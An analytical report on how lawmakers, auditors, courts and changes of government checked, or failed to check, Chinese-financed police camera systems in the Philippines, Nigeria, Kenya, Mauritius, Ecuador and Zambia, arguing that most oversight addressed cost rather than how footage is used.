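People outside the police have six chances to intervene in a purchase. A parliament, finance ministry or central bank may have to approve the loan. Lawmakers vote on the budget, which covers the government's share of the price and later the running costs. During a tender, losing bidders can complain and a procurement regulator can intervene. Auditors can examine the spending, usually after the government has paid. Journalists, campaigners and courts can demand documents at any time, and voters can replace the government.

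A tied loan weakens the early checks, because lawmakers usually see a finished deal, which they can reject but cannot easily amend.

Most of these checks also focus on money. Any lawmaker can ask what a camera costs, but lawmakers can ask who may add a face to the watchlist only if they know the watchlist exists.

### Safe Philippines

The Philippine interior department planned to install 10,000 cameras in Metro Manila and 2,000 in Davao, with software to recognise faces and vehicles. According to BRI Monitor, which tracks Chinese-funded projects, Davao and each city in Metro Manila would have had its own command centre. A national centre at police headquarters would have overseen them.

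China chose which companies could bid. In July 2018 its embassy sent a shortlist from the Chinese commerce ministry, according to a resolution filed in the Senate of the Philippines. The list named China International Telecommunication Construction Corporation (CITCC), China Machinery Engineering Corporation and a consortium that included Huawei. The department disqualified two of the bidders and signed with CITCC on 19 November 2018 for $396.8 million, 0.3 percent below its estimate of $398 million. Huawei then became CITCC's main equipment supplier.

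In a Philippine Senate press release, Senator Ralph Recto objected that the government had set aside 7 billion pesos for the CCTV project by July, four months before it had a supply contract. He called the project "a tied loan and a donor-driven expenditure", but said that Filipinos did need a modern emergency response system. Recto also complained that the state planning agency could not produce documents about the project, according to the Inquirer's *DILG exec urges next admin to pursue CCTV project for PH* (2022).

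In January 2019 the Senate added provisions to its version of the budget to block payment for Safe Philippines, according to Inquirer's *Senate blocks funds for China CCTV project* (2019). The provisions covered "unprogrammed appropriations", standby money the government can spend if extra revenue or a foreign loan arrives. One banned the use of this money for public video surveillance from suppliers that posed serious national security risks or were involved in hacking or espionage cases. The Senate also left the project off a list of 14 foreign-assisted projects that could receive funds.

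President Rodrigo Duterte vetoed the ban when he signed the budget that April. According to BusinessMirror (2019), he objected that the ban limited his power "as chief architect of foreign policy" to enter into loan agreements. He also said that the list of 14 projects would not limit him in negotiating other foreign loans. Under the Philippine constitution, the president needs the agreement of the central bank's Monetary Board to take out a foreign loan, but not a vote of Congress. The veto therefore removed the lawmakers' best chance to stop the project, which was through the budget.

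Even if the ban had survived, it would have protected Filipinos from Chinese espionage more than from their own police. A company without Huawei's reputation could have supplied the same cameras and face recognition, and the ban set no limits on watchlists or stored footage.

The department formally launched the project in November 2019 with five Metro Manila cities. The loan agreement came only in late 2021, and the department dropped the project at about the same time because, as interior undersecretary Epimaco Densing said, "the funds were not released so we could not start it." None of the 12,000 cameras went up. Tupas (2022), in *DILG scraps P20 billion Safe Philippine project*, adds that too little time remained to carry out the project under Duterte, whose single term ended in June 2022.

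The Senate may deserve some of the credit, since its objections could have made finance officials more cautious. But Densing blamed only the late funding and urged the next government to revive the project with a new round of bidding.

President Ferdinand Marcos Jr.'s government is not known to have done so, but Metro Manila has continued to buy surveillance equipment through smaller projects. Biometric Update reported that the metropolitan development authority opened a camera command centre in July 2023 and planned to add face recognition. The centre cost 300 million pesos, less than 2 percent of the price of Safe Philippines. A project of that size doesn't need a Chinese state loan, so it is much less likely to attract a senator's attention.

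State auditors do examine smaller projects. Manila Bulletin's *DILG's P195-M Emergency 911 building remains 'uncompleted'* (2026) reports that the interior department's separate emergency command centre was still unfinished more than two years after its revised deadline. The auditors found that the contractor had billed for more work than it had completed. This may save money, but it does not affect what the centre's staff will be allowed to watch.

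### Nigeria's fifteen years of inquiries

Nigeria awarded ZTE a contract in 2010 without competitive bidding, and the contract reportedly barred public discussion of many aspects of the project (Morris, 2016, *China's ZTE Under Investigation in Nigerian Security Network Failure*). A Nigerian newspaper found that ZTE had installed only 1,000 of the 2,000 planned cameras and that none of those installed worked, according to HumanIPO.

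The House of Representatives has investigated again and again:

- In 2011 it examined how the government had awarded the contract, according to AidData.
- After terrorist attacks in Abuja, it gave three committees two weeks to find out why the cameras had failed to detect crime, as ICIR's *Reps Probe Failure Of $470 Million CCTV Project* reports.
- A later House ordered a new inquiry because nobody had acted on the previous panel's report, according to TheCable's *Again, Reps to probe $470m CCTV contract*. Hearings began in January 2016.
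- In October 2025 the House voted to investigate once more, according to allAfrica's *Reps Probe $460m Abuja CCTV Project Funded By China Loan*. The inquiry was still under way in November 2026, as Diarra (2026), in *Nigeria Probes US$460M Abuja Camera Scheme*, reports.

At one hearing of the latest inquiry, ZTE's representative said the company had delivered and installed everything in the contract, maintained it for six months and handed it over, but that the government then failed to fund it. Lawmakers replied that official records also listed installations in Edo and Ekiti states, where they had seen none. Those records may refer to telephone masts rather than cameras, because the phone network was national, but that would not explain why lawmakers who knew the listed places had seen nothing there.

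The committee told the central bank to suspend further payments to ZTE, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *$460m CCTV Probe*. This probably came too late to save much money, because the finance ministry says the government had drawn the whole Chinese loan by December 2013.

That date is public only because of a lawsuit. In 2019 the finance minister said Nigeria was repaying the loan but added, "I have no information on the status of the CCTV project." SERAP, a Nigerian accountability group, filed a freedom of information request and then sued. The government argued that it had never received the request, but Justice Emeka Nwite held that the law presumes a posted letter was delivered. In May 2023 he ordered the finance ministry to disclose the payments, the contractors and the state of the project, according to SERAP's *Failed Abuja CCTV project*.

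The ministry answered in a letter dated 15 May 2026, three years after the judgment and four months after SERAP began contempt proceedings. According to TheNigeriaLawyer's summary, the ministry disclosed that Nigeria had drawn $399.5 million from China in ten instalments, so the "$460 million loan" in many headlines is wrong. ZTE had delivered 61,970 of 68,005 items, including phones, servers and monitors. The ministry had no detailed records of which local companies received money from the loan.

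SERAP called this partial compliance, according to The Guardian Nigeria's *SERAP demands disclosure of contractors in $460m Abuja CCTV project*. The ministry still had not said how many cameras ZTE installed or whether any work. A delivery rate of 91 percent is weak evidence that the system works, because a working system also needs power, maintenance and trained staff.

The lawsuit showed that a determined group can get past contract secrecy, although it took more than six years. But the court's order covers only money and equipment, so even with full compliance, Nigerians would not learn who may search the footage or how long the police keep it. SERAP could request those rules through the same procedure, but the police might successfully claim an exemption.

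The House inquiries have a more basic limitation as a safeguard for civil liberties. Most of the lawmakers want the cameras to work, so a successful inquiry may lead to more surveillance in Abuja. The National Assembly Library Trust Fund's *House of Reps Investigates Abandoned $460m Surveillance Initiative* links the latest inquiry to public frustration over crime in the capital.

### Kenya's contract on hold

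Kenyan lawmakers had more leverage because they intervened before the government signed. On 5 June 2014 a National Assembly committee resolved to put the Safaricom contract on hold until both the committee and the full Assembly approved it. According to Business Daily, members objected that the government had approached only one company. They also doubted Safaricom's technical capacity and feared that its foreign ownership could expose the police to espionage.

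Safaricom's chief executive then confirmed to the committee, in a session closed to the press, that Huawei would provide the infrastructure. The Standard pointed out that the government had disqualified Huawei from a similar tender two years earlier for lack of capacity.

The committee cleared the Safaricom deal after eight sittings. Kenya's procurement regulator had defended the award, according to The Standard's *Public Procurement Oversight Authority*. The committee accepted that the security situation was too urgent for an open tender, Nation's *Safaricom security deal gets MPs’ nod* reports. It also found that companies that complained about the procurement had not backed up their claims, according to ITWeb Africa's *Committee gives Safaricom Kenya green light on surveillance deal*. Press reports put the price at 12.3, 14.9 or 18.8 billion shillings, perhaps because they counted different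 parts of the contract.

Safaricom and Huawei went on to build the network, so the challenge appears to have delayed them by a few months at most. The committee reported that it set out to establish whether the deal qualified for direct procurement and offered value for money. It could also have made its approval depend on a deletion date for footage or an access log that someone outside the police would read. Kenya had no data protection law until 2019, so such conditions might have been the only detailed rules for the cameras' first five years. No condition from 2014 is known to have limited how police could use footage of the 2024 protesters.

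Kenya's auditor-general came closer to examining how a system was used. In 2012 the government had bought a smaller camera system for central Nairobi from Nanjing Les, a Chinese company. A 2017 audit, which DFRLab describes, found that the police could not run the control room and that its manual was in Chinese. Senior staff had travelled to China for training but spent the visit inspecting equipment. The system also had few access controls, so unauthorised people might have been able to get into it. The Standard's *Why Sh437 million CCTV cameras in Nairobi are not working* adds that up to 42 cameras had broken down because of poor maintenance.

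The audit found weak access control, which bears directly on misuse, but it appeared almost three years after the system was completed. By then, parliament had cleared the much larger Safaricom network. The auditor-general and parliament have another chance with Kenya's planned 25 billion shilling camera programme, if they examine access and retention before the government signs.

### What questions achieved in Mauritius

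In Mauritius, most of the scrutiny began after the police had signed their leases. Even the state auditors could not read the leases in full, but much of what the public knows still came from opposition politicians and journalists.

The police testimony in court about who held the recordings was probably the most useful information about how the system operated. Vague answers are riskier for a witness under oath than for an official answering a parliamentary question.

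The scrutiny in Mauritius revealed the delays, a dispute over who held the data, and part of the cost, but there is no clear evidence that it changed how the police use the cameras. Wairagala Wakabi, co-editor of the Institute of Development Studies' 2026 report, told CIVICUS that parliaments in the 11 countries it covers rarely have information about how these systems store data or who has access to them.

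### Do new governments switch the cameras off?

Ecuador has had three new presidents since Rafael Correa, whose government built ECU-911, and the system has remained in place under all of them. The first, Lenín Moreno, had been Correa's vice-president, so his election in 2017 was a weak test of whether a change of president would limit the system. Moreno promised restraint, but the intelligence agency still had access to the video in 2019. Guillermo Lasso, who had run against both men, won in 2021 and also kept the cameras.

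Under Daniel Noboa, the intelligence law of 2025 loosened the legal limits on the system. Rules on face recognition and data retention did not tighten them until 2026, nine years after Correa left office. A change of government alone evidently did little to restrict the system.

Zambia's purchase went ahead even though ZTE's first contract was cancelled. Voters then removed the government in 2021, but the new government is not known to have dismantled the cameras. CIVICUS still listed Zambia among the 11 African buyers in April 2026, but the list records investment, not current use, so it doesn't show whether the new government restricted the system.

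Mauritian voters also replaced their government in November 2024, after leaked recordings of private phone calls became a major campaign issue. The new ministers could read leases that they could only ask about while in opposition. It is unclear whether they have used that access to restrict the cameras.

New governments have several reasons to keep an inherited system. Crime is still a problem, and a government that removes cameras risks blame for the next murder. The government must usually repay the loan whether or not the cameras run, so switching them off saves only the running costs. Debt cannot fully explain this, because Ecuador's eight-year loan, on its original terms, would have ended around 2020, before Lasso took office.

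The most worrying reason is that the cameras are as useful to the new leaders as they were to the old ones. An election may protect the people the last government watched, especially those who become ministers, but the new government will have opponents it could watch too.

The table separates the effect of each check on the purchase from its effect on use.

| Check | Effect on the purchase | Effect on how police used the system |
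|---|---|---|
| Philippine Senate's budget ban, 2019 | None after the veto, though the dispute may have caused delay | None directly |
| Late Philippine loan, 2021 | Ended the project | Prevented any use |
| Nigerian House inquiries, since 2011 | Exposed failures and tried to stop payments | None known |
| Nigerian disclosure judgment, 2023 | Revealed payments and deliveries | None known |
| Kenyan committee, 2014 | Delayed the signing | None known |
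| Kenyan audit, 2017 | Exposed faults in an older system | None known |
| Mauritian auditors, opposition and press | Revealed part of the cost and the delays | None known |
| Ecuador's new presidents, since 2017 | None | A promise of restraint, while the agency kept its access until at least 2019 |
| Zambia's new government, 2021 | None known | Unclear |

Oversight may have an effect even where none is known, because a police chief who expects an audit or a hostile question may behave more carefully, and nobody would record it.

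### When the cameras simply don't work

Broken equipment has probably prevented more surveillance in Nigeria than all of the House inquiries. But this protection is accidental and ends when somebody repairs the system, while a rule that footage must be deleted after a week, for example, still applies after the repair.

In 2023 Nigeria's government set up a team to oversee MPS Technologies, a private company hired to repair, upgrade and operate the ZTE network. According to Ejike's *Federal Govt Inaugurates Team On $470m Security Camera Project*, the team will meet quarterly to track the company's performance. Its members come from several ministries, the police, the national security adviser's office and the agency that regulates concessions. The list that the Federal Ministry of Information published includes nobody from a data protection or human rights body.

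Technology Times reports that the police ministry wants to expand well beyond the original 2,000 cameras, with cameras in every state and local government area and links to identity and crime databases. The failure of the original cameras may therefore give Nigerians little protection from the next system.

Poor data can also limit surveillance for a time. Kenya's police reportedly lack a database of citizens' faces, but the planned link to the national identity register would give them one. In Buenos Aires, by contrast, poor data led to wrongful detentions.

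Broken cameras may hinder police investigating street crime more than an agency watching government critics. If only 400 of a city's 1,000 cameras work, police investigating robberies lose most of their coverage. An agency that wants to watch 20 party offices needs only 20 working cameras, and it can ask technicians to repair those first. A reported malfunction can also shield officials from an investigation, as it may have done after the 2024 protests in Nairobi.

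If the police lack the staff to run their own control room, the supplier's engineers may have to run it, as the Nairobi audit suggests. Those engineers then have access to the footage, possibly without the legal duties of a police officer.

When a surveillance network breaks down, a government could add safeguards by treating the repair as a new purchase. Before the network restarted, the police would have to state its purpose, assess the risks and set a data retention period, and a body outside the police would have to approve the plan. The Buenos Aires courts imposed a similar condition when they made a restart depend on working oversight. Nigeria could still do this by adding an independent member to its oversight team and barring MPS Technologies from switching on face recognition until that member approves the watchlist rules.
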